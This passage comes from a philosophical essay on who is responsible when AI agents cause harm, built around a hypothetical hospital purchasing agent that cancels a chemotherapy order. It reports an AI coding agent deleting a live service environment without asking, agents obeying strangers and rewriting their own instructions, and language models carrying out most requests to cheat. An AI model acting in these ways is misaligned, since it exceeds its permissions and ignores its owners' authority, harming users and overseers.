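Agents make some of these barriers higher. Engineers can't find and remove a language model's errors one at a time, as they can with ordinary bugs, so they can more easily call those errors inevitable. An agent is also a more convincing scapegoat than a faulty program, because it appears to make decisions. Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Agentic AI*, note that developers can distance themselves from a bad outcome by pointing out that the agent acted autonomously and at the user's request.

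*No One to Blame* (2026) distinguishes the dilution of accountability inside an organisation from dilution between organisations. Dilution between organisations is often harder to deal with, because no manager is in charge of the whole chain. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment. Few companies keep good records across the supply chain, so each can plausibly blame another. Someone may still be at fault, but the patients may be unable to find out who.

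### Where engineers think their job ends

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI, most of them for about an hour. They recruited participants through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid recruitment services and referrals. The participants came from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects on four continents, and all but one identified as men.

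The participants readily agreed that AI can do harm, but they usually thought that preventing it was someone else's job. Widder and Nafus connect this to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts that an engineer can use without knowing how they work inside. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but the participants applied the same thinking to people. One compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment that a customer then uses to make a gun barrel. He didn't see how he could prevent that, since he hadn't made the gun. Another built demonstrations of machine translation out of open-source components. He didn't take full responsibility for the components, and he left it to the client who would deploy the service to deal with any bias in the translations.

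Participants believed they had more control over a product's effects the closer they worked to its final use. But even some who worked close to that point were glad to be kept apart from users. The technical lead of a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients described his program managers as a buffer and thought he shouldn't join conversations with customers.

Employers encouraged this separation. One participant had no time in his week to think about responsible AI, because nobody above him had asked for it. Another learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts on ethical grounds, and wished he could have been involved. Some teams gave the job of documenting a model's risks to contractors. Growth mattered too. One participant knew all his clients at the time, but expected to lose track of what they were doing once there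 were 10,000 of them.

Other participants found they had more control than this way of thinking suggests. One team removed parts of a tool that would have made it easy to turn face detection (finding a face in a picture) into facial recognition (identifying whose face it is). A determined person could still do it, but with more work. A client asked another team for a system to track the movements of garment workers. An engineer on the team watched the client's videos of people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the system would report a resting worker as doing nothing. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client went away.

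The study shows what these engineers believed about their responsibility, not how much they had. The pipe-maker's excuse is good if he can't tell which of a thousand customers makes guns and has no practical way to stop them. It is much weaker for an engineer who sells a purchasing agent to hospitals, because she knows what the agent will buy.

### Passing responsibility on

Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, found a similar pattern in Australia. They interviewed 21 practitioners, seven each from universities, the public sector and private companies, for an average of 48 minutes. The participants' systems ranged from government chatbots to autonomous weapons. Orr and Davis deliberately left ethics undefined and sorted the participants' comments on it into themes.

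The practitioners placed much of the responsibility on the lawmakers, employers and clients who set the terms of their work. One said that organisations first ask whether something is legal, and that ethics is "nice to think about". Another praised their company as highly ethical but couldn't remember what its motto stood for. Once a product was finished, the practitioners passed responsibility to the users and to the machine, which might change in ways nobody expected.

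The practitioners did keep some responsibility for themselves. As one of them put it, someone always tells you what to do, but not how to do it. Clients rarely understood the technical choices well enough to make them, so the practitioners had to decide alone, sometimes in an afternoon when a better method would have taken a week. In the hospital case, these technical choices matter most. The purchasing manager asked the agent to avoid paying twice, but an engineer decided how alike two orders must be before the agent treats them as duplicates.

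The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury uses the term *moral outsourcing* for handing ethical decisions to something outside oneself, often an algorithm. An engineer who says the model learned the behaviour by itself is doing this, and so is a hospital that says the agent cancelled the order. Relying on others can be reasonable, as when an engineer asks a lawyer whether the firm may sell its agent. But the lawyer's answer doesn't settle whether the firm tested the agent enough, which the engineer is better placed to judge.

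### Other people's choices, and other agents'

An engineer can be less responsible for a harm when someone else later makes a free and informed choice that leads to it. Suppose the software firm had made every cancellation wait for approval and explained why, and the purchasing manager had turned off the approval step to save a few minutes. Most of the blame would then be hers. But if the agent asked for approval four hundred times a night, the firm should have expected hospitals to turn that step off.

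Even at a distance from the consequences, some engineers feel responsible for choices they can't control, though this feeling doesn't prove that they are to blame. In *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust*, an engineer who works on drones describes constantly worrying that others will use them to kill. The engineer wonders whether to stop, keep working without thinking about it, or stay and try to make sure that others develop such drones responsibly.

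The case is different when another AI agent makes the intervening choice. If AI systems can't be responsible, as *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* also holds, an agent can't take over responsibility as the purchasing manager can. Suppose the supplier also uses an agent, which receives the cancellation and confirms it without querying it. This makes the chain longer without adding a person who approved the cancellation. The first agent's engineers may still have a partial excuse if they couldn't have foreseen how the two agents would interact.

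Responsibility can also be divided when an agent obeys the wrong person. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's owner, who sets it up and controls its permissions, from the provider, which supplies the model, and from non-owners, who can message the agent but have no authority over it. In the paper's tests, agents sometimes followed non-owners' instructions. A non-owner who asks for something harmful needs the agent to comply, which depends partly on how the provider trained it, while the owner decided what the agent could access. The agents could also rewrite their own operating instructions, so an agent may no longer be following the instructions its owner wrote.

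Shapira and colleagues leave open who should answer for the harm in such cases. Reed and colleagues propose dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. By that standard, a stranger who tricks an agent into revealing patients' records is clearly to blame. The hospital may also be to blame if it gave the agent unnecessary access to records, and so may the laboratory if it knew that the model followed strangers' instructions but warned no one.

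### Someone else pays

Suppose another week of tests would cost the software firm £20,000 and would prevent, on average, £100,000 of harm to hospitals and patients. The tests are worth doing, but if the firm will never have to pay for the harm, it saves £20,000 by skipping them. Nissenbaum's fourth barrier, ownership without liability, is so damaging because it creates this incentive. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) object that operators, data annotators and users bear the consequences of agents' failures while vendors take the benefits.

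The firm may have been careless because it didn't bear the cost, but that is no excuse, since it doesn't change what the firm knew or could control. If anything, a firm that profits from a risk to other people has more reason to take care. The individual engineer is in a different position. She probably won't receive any of the £20,000, and the saving affects her through the deadline she is given.

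Bad publicity can make the responsible companies bear some of the consequences. One of Widder and Nafus's participants said that his company dropped a customer after the press reported that the customer was using his team's software unethically. But publicity is an unreliable substitute for making companies pay for harm. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* points out that companies can also suffer for problems that began elsewhere in the supply chain. For example, newspapers may write about a hospital without mentioning the firm that supplied its software.

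### How people stop feeling responsible

The psychologist Albert Bandura developed the theory of moral disengagement to explain how people with ordinary moral standards can do wrong without feeling guilty. According to the summary in *The Dark Web of Machiavellianism and Psychopathy*, an article about IT organisations, people normally condemn themselves when their conduct falls short of their own standards. Bandura described ways they avoid this. They can redescribe what they are doing, as when an engineer calls a missed cancer treatment an "edge case". They can see the decision as someone else's, such as the product manager's. They can avoid learning the results by never reading complaints. Or they can blame the victim, for example by saying the hospital should have studied the manual.

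None of this makes an engineer less responsible, because talking herself out of guilt doesn't change what she did or could have known. Sometimes it adds a further fault. An engineer who stops reading complaints because they upset her is responsible for her own ignorance and can't use it as an excuse.

Experiments suggest that delegating to a machine makes this kind of avoidance easier. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments, most of them using a game in which participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some made the reports themselves, while others used one of three methods to tell a machine how to report for them. Two studies, with 597 and 801 participants, had nearly the same results.

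| How the participant reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Made the reports personally | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

To cheat, participants who wrote rules had to tell the machine to report, say, a six whenever the die showed a two. Those who used the dial could set it to favor profit without specifying any false report. The figure for the dial should be read with caution, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, and a person choosing at random would have picked it about 14% of the time. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues analyzed the reported numbers instead, so the difference doesn't depend on how they classified the settings.

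In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language. In the die game, they asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked people. In a second game, about declaring income for tax, they asked machines for slightly more cheating. Human and machine agents differed much more in how often they complied. People carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 95% of them in the die game and 60% in the tax game. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced them, so the rates may be different now. Cheating fell most when the user's instructions ended by explicitly forbidding that particular kind of cheating.

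Like the purchasing manager, the participants were delegating a task and weren't engineers. They also played for cents. Engineers choose training data and set goals, so the same temptation may affect them, but these experiments can't show that it does. The results are still relevant to what engineers build, because a firm that gives hospitals a dial marked "maximise savings" makes it easier for them to ask for something they wouldn't put into words. Köbis and colleagues therefore advise against interfaces that help people claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret their instructions.

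### Engineers as minor moral agents

*Excuses, excuses* (Griffin, Green and Welie, 2025) argues that engineers are in a contradictory position. They are central to the business and science of AI, but others treat them as marginal moral agents, and their workplaces let them avoid thinking about their own responsibilities. The article calls this morally unjustifiable.

Griffin, Green and Welie consider what a professional role can excuse, drawing on Arthur Applbaum's work on adversary roles such as the lawyer's and Alasdair MacIntyre's account of moral agency. According to Devdiscourse's *‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame*, they take three conditions from MacIntyre. Engineers must see themselves as more than their role, belong to a community that discusses moral questions, and work somewhere that allows them to act on their judgment. Drawing on earlier studies of engineers,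 they conclude that many feel responsible for more than their job description. Engineers often lack colleagues who will examine their choices and an employer who will let them act.

Devdiscourse also reports the article's replies to four excuses. Some engineers say they answer only for the uses they intended, but anyone who foresees a misuse has a duty to try to prevent it. Others say they can't know how people will use a system, but they choose and prepare its data, which puts them in a good position to anticipate problems. Those who say their employer forced them often still have discretion over a model's parameters and thresholds. Others say some harm is inevitable, which the article treats as a reason to reduce harm rather than ignore it.

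These replies are strongest where the engineer had a real choice. The engineer who sets the threshold for duplicates can't claim she was forced to choose it, even if she had no say over the release date. The reply about ignorance goes too far when applied to engineers at the laboratory, since they learn little about hospital pharmacies from preparing general training data.

Griffin also thinks that treating engineers as minor agents makes them behave that way. In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, she says that because society doesn't take engineers seriously as moral actors, they don't have to take themselves seriously either. She adds that it suits companies to treat them as replaceable "code monkeys". A company that used her argument to blame its engineers, without giving them the time or authority to act differently, would be making them scapegoats.

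### An agent with only one builder

Llorca Albareda argues that the AI gap reduces to the problems of many hands and collective agency, depending on what kind of agent an AI system is. If it is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, then people and machine together form a collective agent, and the question is how groups can be responsible. If it can't bear responsibility, whether or not it is a moral agent in some other sense, then the question is which of the humans is responsible, which is the problem of many hands. In an extended abstract of the argument, he acknowledges that AI adds new things to be responsible for, such as huge datasets and the criteria used in training, and that its effects are unusually widespread.

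One way to test this is to imagine an agent that only one person built. Suppose Lena, a programmer who owns a small clinic, builds her own purchasing agent. If she used a commercial model, hundreds of other people would have contributed to the agent and Llorca Albareda's argument would still apply, so suppose she collects the data and trains a small model herself. She runs the agent in her clinic, and one night it cancels an order for a reason that no reasonable test would have revealed.

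Lena did everything, so the problem of many hands no longer arises, and if the agent can't bear responsibility, there is no responsible collective either. Yet Matthias's question remains, because Lena had neither the knowledge nor the control to prevent this failure. Llorca Albareda could reply, as Köhler, Roughley and Sauer would, that it was an accident. That may well be right, but it would mean that there is no gap, not that the gap is a problem of many hands. Llorca Albareda's argument works for most actual agents, which are built by many people, but it leaves out the unforeseeable failures that Matthias had in mind.

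Lena's case also shows how much the involvement of other people can obscure an engineer's responsibility. *Mele's Digital Zygote* argues that the makers of a neural network can be blamed for falling short of accepted standards for training and evaluation, as well as for negligence. This second ground for blame applies even if they didn't foresee the harm. If Lena was at fault in either way, she can't excuse herself by saying that testing was another team's job or that her supplier kept the risk secret.

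### When the developer runs its own agent

A company is in much the same position as Lena when it builds an agent and uses it in its own business. In December 2025, according to Medsker and Virmani, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a defect in a service that shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending. Without asking anyone, the agent deleted the service's live environment to rebuild it, and the service was down for 13 hours for customers in mainland China.

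Amazon called this user error, because the engineer using Kiro had broader permissions than appropriate. Medsker and Virmani object that the engineer had no means of stopping the agent in time. They also report that Amazon had a rule requiring two people to approve such changes, but had written it for human engineers and never extended it to agents. Blame often falls on the person nearest to the machine, but whether this was user error or design error makes little difference to Amazon's responsibility, because the company made the tool, employed the engineer, set the permissions and wrote the approval rule.

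The laboratory in the hospital case could say that it didn't know where its model would run or what the agent would be able to delete, but Amazon couldn't make that excuse. An engineer on the Kiro team may still have known very little about the service that went down, but that was because of how Amazon divided its own work, which Amazon could change.

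## Responsibility without fault, and responsibility of companies and machines

Amazon could not blame another firm for what Kiro did, because people inside Amazon had made every relevant choice. In the hospital case, three organisations made the choices, and all three may have chosen carefully. Suppose the laboratory published its model's known failures, the firm tested the agent on thousands of realistic orders, and the hospital followed the instructions. The agent still cancelled the chemotherapy, for a reason that no reasonable test would have revealed. Köhler, Roughley and Sauer would call this an accident. Other writers think someone still has to answer for it. They propose people who accept responsibility without having done wrong, the company, or the agent itself.

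### Signing in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, agree with Sparrow that it would be unfair to blame a programmer for what a truly autonomous weapon does, and pointless to blame the weapon. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a senior person, such as a general or a president, agrees beforehand to take the blame or praise for whatever the weapons do. The agreement itself connects the signer to the weapons' actions, even if the signer didn't cause them, much as a word refers to a thing only because speakers agree that it does. Champagne and Tonkens distinguish this from scapegoating because the signer gives informed consent, in exchange for the prestige of high office. A ship's captain already accepts blame for the officers' misconduct as part of the job.

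Nobody should deploy the weapon unless someone is willing to sign for it, and anyone who does sign has a strong reason to check it first. Champagne and Tonkens suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign, since enough refusals might stop the development of such weapons.

The hospital's director could likewise accept responsibility in writing before the agent places its first order. Her commitment would be less open-ended than a general's. If tests show one wrongful cancellation in every 10,000 checks, she knows roughly what risk she is accepting, and she can insist that a pharmacist approve any change to a cancer-drug order. But she might instead hand the form to the purchasing manager, who may feel she has to sign to keep her job. Champagne and Tonkens hold that a forced signature isn't binding and that responsibility arguably falls on whoever forced it. That seems right, though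 pressure at work is often hard to prove.

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener objects that no signature can make someone blameworthy. A careless director is to blame whether or not she signed, and blaming a careful one is a mistake even if she did, just as people don't come to deserve hatred by giving others permission to hate them. Punishment raises the same difficulty, because a criminal conviction condemns the offender. The law punishes some offences without proof of fault, but most are minor and carry little stigma, unlike war crimes. Kiener adds that the burden is fair only if officers are free to refuse it, but if they do refuse, the responsibility gap remains.

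He is right about blame, but a company can sign an agreement to pay for harm, and that promise is binding even if the company took every care. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe Google's promise to assume the legal risk if someone makes a copyright claim against a user of its Duet AI tool. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) report in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that some makers of self-driving cars have pledged to bear responsibility for any accident their cars cause.

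### Choosing to owe an explanation

Kiener (2025) thinks that people can close part of the responsibility gap at will, but only the part concerned with answerability. He treats taking responsibility as a normative power, an ability to create a duty by declaring it, as people do when they promise. His argument follows the philosopher David Owens's account of promising. When someone promises to help a friend move house, the friend gains the authority to insist on the help or waive it. Owens thinks promises bind because having this authority is good for people.

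Kiener argues that people who have suffered harm similarly want someone to *owe* them an explanation, so that they have a say in what happens next. If nobody owes them one, a person who helped to make or use the system can take on the duty. A stranger can't, because their offer to do so would seem irrelevant or even insulting. The offer is worth most from someone who was close to the harm and whose work contributed a lot to it.

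Tom, the careful engineer whose agent cancelled the chemotherapy, could therefore write to the patients and undertake to answer their questions. He would then have to continue until they had their answers or released him. If he were explaining and fixing the agent only out of kindness, he would owe them nothing and could stop after the first angry letter. Kiener also holds that a real apology admits responsibility, so without taking responsibility Tom could express only regret. His duties are still explanation, apology, repair and prevention, and he doesn't deserve blame for having offered them.

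Tom could also refuse to accept responsibility. Kiener replies that accepting can be obligatory when the harm is severe and nobody else could accept in a meaningful way, and that it could be a condition of certain jobs. But if Tom must accept for the first reason, the patients already have a complaint against him when he refuses, so his declaration seems unnecessary. Kiener thinks that accepting still turns a vague duty into a specific one and lets the patients know whom to ask.

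### What the lorry driver owes

Kiener thinks that a person can be answerable without consent. In *AI and Responsibility* he argues that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they fulfilled that duty perfectly. He argues for a duty using the case of the faultless lorry driver, which Williams used to describe agent-regret.

If the driver told the child's parents that it was bad luck and had nothing to do with him, most people would find that callous, although he drove faultlessly. To explain why, Kiener borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason to do something doesn't disappear when someone fails to do it. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. In the same way, the driver's duty to protect pedestrians still gives him a reason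 to act after the child dies. He should tell the parents what happened and assure them that he took care. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of the case and doesn't claim to have proved it. The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees. He thinks that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and nothing was wrong with the driver's judgment.

Kiener's two conditions distinguish the parties in the hospital case fairly well. The electricity supplier contributed to the cancellation but had no duty to guard against wrong drug orders, so it owes the patients no answer. The firm's engineers contributed and had that duty, so they do owe an answer. The laboratory's engineers also contributed, but their duty was more general, so they owe an explanation of why the model confuses similar records but not of why nobody checked a cancer-drug order.

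Even a small contribution is enough to make someone answerable. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that speeds a self-driving car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car crashes, and neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan are each answerable, though the one who contributed less may have a weaker duty and be called on second. By this reasoning, Kiener says, AI creates an abundance of responsible people, not a responsibility gap.

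Having many people responsible doesn't much help a patient who writes to forty of them and hears from each about a different component. That is a good reason for one person to volunteer, or for the firm to appoint someone, to explain the failure as a whole.

### Moral entanglement

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) explains the same duty through close relationships. At a family dinner, a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents should apologise, make sure the cousin isn't hurt and help to clean up, although they did nothing wrong themselves. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, they would have failed to grasp something about being parents.

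Goetze calls the parents *morally entangled* with the child. The way they raised the child helped to form its behaviour, so it is unclear where their agency ends and the child's begins. The lorry driver is entangled with his own past self, because he can't help asking what he might have done differently. Engineers are entangled with an agent because they chose its training data and the reward it learned from, and decided when its training was finished. When the agent does harm, they should help put things right and help the people affected make sense of what happened. They may also need to change the product or give up the contract. When it does good, they can take some of the credit, as proud parents do.

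A person can be entangled without consenting to it. According to Goetze, a strong entanglement creates an obligation and a weak one only a reason, and the strength depends on how central the relationship is to the person's identity. The engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed often saw dealing with harm to users as somebody else's job. If such an engineer regards her work as a way to pay the rent, she seems to owe the patients less than a colleague who takes pride in it, which is an awkward consequence of Goetze's view.

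Goetze also argues that engineers are best placed to foresee and correct harm. Yet Goetze rejects professional codes as a solution to the gap, partly because being well placed to act doesn't explain why someone should be responsible. The choices that engineers built into the agent are a firmer basis for the duty, because they don't depend on whether an engineer loves her job.

An engineer can therefore refuse, without blame, to accept responsibility for everything an agent might do, but she still has to explain her own part in what it does.

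### When the company is the one at fault

The patients might prefer an answer from the firm rather than from Tom. He may have changed jobs, while the firm still has the test records, the money and the power to change the agent. But people disagree about whether a company can itself be responsible or is just a name for the people in it.

Christian List and Philip Pettit defend company responsibility in their book *Group Agency* (2011). They argue that others can fairly hold a group responsible if it meets three conditions:

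1. The group faces a choice between options that are better or worse, or right or wrong.
2. It has the understanding and the evidence to judge those options.
3. It has the control it needs to choose between them.

A crowd on a station platform does not meet the second condition, because it cannot reach a judgment as a group. A software firm can meet all three, because it has committees that weigh evidence and procedures that turn their decisions into action.

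A firm's decision can also differ from what most of its members think, a problem List and Pettit call the *discursive dilemma*. Suppose the firm's rule is to release an agent if a committee finds, by majority vote, that the tests were adequate and that the warnings are too.

| Committee member | Tests adequate? | Warnings adequate? | Would release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of engineering | Yes | Yes | Yes |
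| Head of safety | Yes | No | No |
| Head of sales | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The firm releases the agent although two of the three members think it isn't ready. Each member answered both questions honestly, and if the rule had worked well for years, its author may not be at fault either. But the firm had two senior people who could each see a reason to wait, and it could have added a final vote. It is fair to criticise the firm for that even if no member deserves much criticism.

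This helps when no individual is to blame because the firm divided up the work, but not when everyone, including the firm, was careful. If no reasonable test would have revealed the failure, the firm knew no more about it than its engineers did and is no more to blame than they are. The firm is still the natural body to explain the failure and, unlike Tom, it can make sure every other hospital hears about it.

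Champagne and Tonkens point out that fining a company works only because the fine hurts people with a stake in it. Those people may have had no say in the company's decision. If the deployer is a public hospital, a fine could take money from the patients the hospital is supposed to help.

### Whether the company's responsibility lets engineers off

An engineer can be responsible even when her company is too, because blame doesn't shrink when more parties share it, as with the three people who pushed a car into a river. If she saw the agent merging orders and kept quiet, the firm's bad release rule doesn't excuse her, because it doesn't change what she knew or did.

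But the company's responsibility can hide an individual employee's. An inquiry may stop once it has named the company, especially if the company pays quickly. The engineers then never have to explain their choices, and the patients learn only that the company regrets what happened. On Goetze's account, there is reason to go further, because employees can owe an explanation of how their company's processes led to a harm even if they had no direct role in it. The committee members are in this position. They are not much to blame, but only they can tell the patients that two members would have waited.

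### Making the agent a legal person

A company is an artificial person that the law created because it was useful. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for some AI agents. It sets aside the question of what a person really is and treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society grants for practical purposes and can grant separately. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it was conscious. An AI agent could be open to sanctions without having a right to vote. It would need a stable identity, such as an entry in a register or a cryptographic address, so that people could find it and bring a claim against it.

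Leibo and colleagues' main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, it keeps running, and years later it does harm. They compare it to a ship. Shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so maritime law lets a court arrest the ship itself. If the owner doesn't appear and settle the claim, the court can sell the ship and pay the victims. In the same way, a court could seize an agent's funds or "arrest" its software.

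This would not help the chemotherapy patients, because everyone knows who owns the purchasing agent and the only money it can spend is the hospital's. Arresting its software would also stop the next drug order. Personhood is more useful against an agent that has money but no traceable owner, such as an automated supplier that takes the hospital's payment and never delivers.

### Whether an optimising system can respond to norms

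Unlike arresting a ship, blaming someone requires that they have some understanding. Sarma (2026) argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that systems trained by optimisation can't have the kind of understanding that responsibility requires, however capable they become.

The argument depends on a distinction between rules and norms. "Never cancel an order marked urgent" is a rule that an engineer can program. "Don't cancel an order without good evidence that it is a duplicate" is a norm, because it applies to situations that no list of rules anticipated. Sarma claims that a system can be governed by norms only if it can treat some limits as absolute, so that no benefit outweighs them, and can stop when it is about to cross one, even if carrying on has the highest expected value. For example, when an aircraft's instruments contradict each other in a storm, an autopilot goes on calculating,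 while a human pilot recognises that the calculation no longer makes sense and stops relying on it.

Sarma then looks at how developers train language models with human feedback. People rank the model's answers, and a second model learns from these rankings to give each answer a single score. Further training adjusts the language model to raise that score. Accuracy, politeness and safety all count towards the same number, so a gain in one can make up for a loss in another. Even an enormous penalty only subtracts from the total. Sarma concludes that such a system has no absolute limits and nothing outside the optimisation that could make it stop, so it is an instrument and only people can be accountable for what it does.

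This is a fair description of the training objective, but it doesn't settle what the trained model is like. In use, the model calculates which words are likely to come next and doesn't normally calculate a reward. A process that maximises one quantity can produce something that doesn't maximise it. Natural selection, for example, favours only reproductive success, yet it produced people who keep promises even when doing so harms their own interests. Sarma replies in effect that people use optimisation without being wholly determined by it. Whether the same could be true of a neural network depends on what it has learned, which the training objective alone can't show. In a 2021 article on groups and AI, List tentatively allows that an AI system could one day qualify as a responsible agent, as a company can.

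There are simpler reasons to think the purchasing agent isn't responsible. It shows no sign of understanding why a missed cancer treatment matters, and blaming it would achieve nothing. Sarma's argument doesn't count against the proposal for legal personhood, because a court can seize money from something that doesn't respond to norms.

### Hiding behind the machine

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use the legal personhood of machines to escape their own liability. For example, the software firm could register each purchasing agent as a separate legal person with £100 in assets and tell the patients to sue the agent instead of the firm.

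The history of shipping gives some support to this worry. After the *Titanic* sank, the ship's owner asked US courts to limit the company's liability to the ship's remaining value plus the earnings from the voyage. That came to about $92,000, while claims totalled about $16 million. Even without a change in the law, a machine can draw attention away from its makers. Lima and colleagues argue that an AI system that explains its decisions may look like a suitable target for blame, and that designers could exploit this.

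A defender of limited personhood can reply that the law could allow claims against the agent and leave every claim against the firm and the hospital in place. And if an agent really has no owner, its legal personhood would not shield anybody from liability.

That reply is reasonable, but it gives companies a reason to make their agents look ownerless. To prevent this, the law would have to treat releasing an untraceable agent as a wrong in itself. The person who released it would then be at fault, as in other cases of tracing, and the agent's money would be additional compensation for the victims. Without such a rule, the objection seems decisive for agents that companies sell.

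### Dividing responsibility between developers and users

If the agent can't take responsibility, people have to share it. Clatterbuck and colleagues build on work by the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who argues that an AI system often acts jointly with people. He imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, but the adult bears most or all of the responsibility because the adult planned the robbery and would step in if necessary.

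Clatterbuck and colleagues use a set of distinctions from Shoemaker to describe what the adult has and the child lacks. The hospital examples in the table are new.

| Level | What it takes | In the bank robbery | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Contributing to the outcome, with or without intending to | A driver has a seizure and crashes into the bank, which lets the robber in | The agent merges two orders |
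| Attributability | Intending the act, even with little idea of the reasons for it | The child thinks the robbery is a game | A temporary worker switches the agent on because someone asked |
| Answerability | Being able to give one's reasons | The child knows it is about money but not why stealing is wrong | A new clerk knows that the agent prevents double payments but not that a missing order can harm patients |
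| Accountability | Understanding the moral importance of the act | The adult | The head of pharmacy |

"Answerability" here means being able to give one's reasons, whereas Kiener uses it to mean owing an explanation. Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that present AI systems get beyond the first level, and they don't expect accountable ones soon. Developers and users therefore have to be accountable.

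How much responsibility each party bears depends on who was supervising, which is partly a design decision. Clatterbuck and colleagues follow Nyholm in comparing two accidents from 2016. A Tesla in autonomous mode hit a truck that its sensors had not detected. If the driver had instructions to watch the road and be ready to take over, it could make sense to hold the driver accountable. A Google self-driving car hit a bus that it had predicted would give way. The person inside had no supervising role, and Google monitored and updated the car, so Google was at least partly responsible, which it accepted.

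Developers also affect how responsibility is shared when they decide who sets an agent's attitude to risk. They can build a proxy that copies its user's attitude, a tool with one fixed attitude, or something in between that lets users choose but rules out reckless settings. If the hospital chose a setting that cancels an order at the first hint of duplication, it is responsible for that choice, and the firm is responsible for having offered such a setting to a hospital.

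Developers can shift responsibility to users too easily, for example by writing in the manual that users must supervise the agent at all times, which nobody can do overnight. An instruction to supervise should move responsibility to users only if they have the time, the information and the means to intervene. If the agent shows the purchasing manager both orders and waits for her decision, the hospital should be the first to explain a wrongful cancellation to the patients. If the agent runs while she sleeps and only the firm's staff can see what it is doing, the firm should explain first, even when nobody there did anything wrong.

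## Whom people blame when an AI system does harm

Even if the firm promptly and fully explains the cancelled order, the patients may want somebody punished. Psychology experiments and a few real accidents provide evidence about whom people blame, which is a separate question from whom they ought to blame.

### The wish to punish

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that autonomous machines will create a *retribution gap*, in which people want someone punished but nobody deserves it. People who suffer harm look for a culprit, and robots will cause more of the harm as they do more work. Danaher thinks that often neither the robot nor its makers will deserve punishment, for reasons much like those of Matthias and Sparrow. He thinks compensation is an easier problem, because victims can be paid through strict liability or an insurance fund.

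Danaher supports his claim about human psychology with evidence that every known society punishes, and that people in experiments will pay to punish someone who breaks a group's rules. They choose punishments based more on how blameworthy the offender seems than on what would deter others.

Danaher also sets a high standard for deserving punishment. The person must have intended the harm or been reckless or grossly negligent; ordinary negligence isn't enough. So his gap can exist even when somebody is at fault. If the firm's engineer forgot one sensible test, the patients can fairly blame her, but on Danaher's standard she doesn't deserve punishment. If she saw the agent merge orders and kept quiet, she may well have been reckless, in which case there is no gap.

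Someone who believes in retribution could object that nothing is wrong here, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. Danaher agrees. His gap is between the punishment people want and the punishment they can justly have, and he doesn't claim that anyone must fill it. He worries that people who can't satisfy their wish to punish might, for example, punish the wrong person or lose faith in the courts. Making executives answer for their machines as commanders answer for their troops could also lead to punishing the wrong person. Danaher's example is Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general executed for his soldiers' crimes although he had allegedly not known of them.

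### Blaming the nearest human

People often wrongly blame whoever was closest to the machine. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human operator can absorb blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. The operator is then held responsible for something they had only limited control over.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so they had to judge it by a tank that stayed full. Managers had also put up with clogged filters for weeks. Newspapers still reported the accident mainly as human error.

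After the Therac-25 radiotherapy overdoses, by contrast, the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the public heard about them only after months of inquiry, and that the technicians could not see that the machine had failed. Operators are more likely to be blamed when the news is immediate and they seem to have had a chance to step in. By that reasoning, sending the purchasing manager a long overnight summary could make her position worse, because she would seem to have had a chance to stop the cancellation even if nobody could have found it in the summary.

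### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to take over if the software failed.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking, and its own system relied on the operator to handle emergencies. Vasquez was looking down until about one second before the car hit Herzberg.

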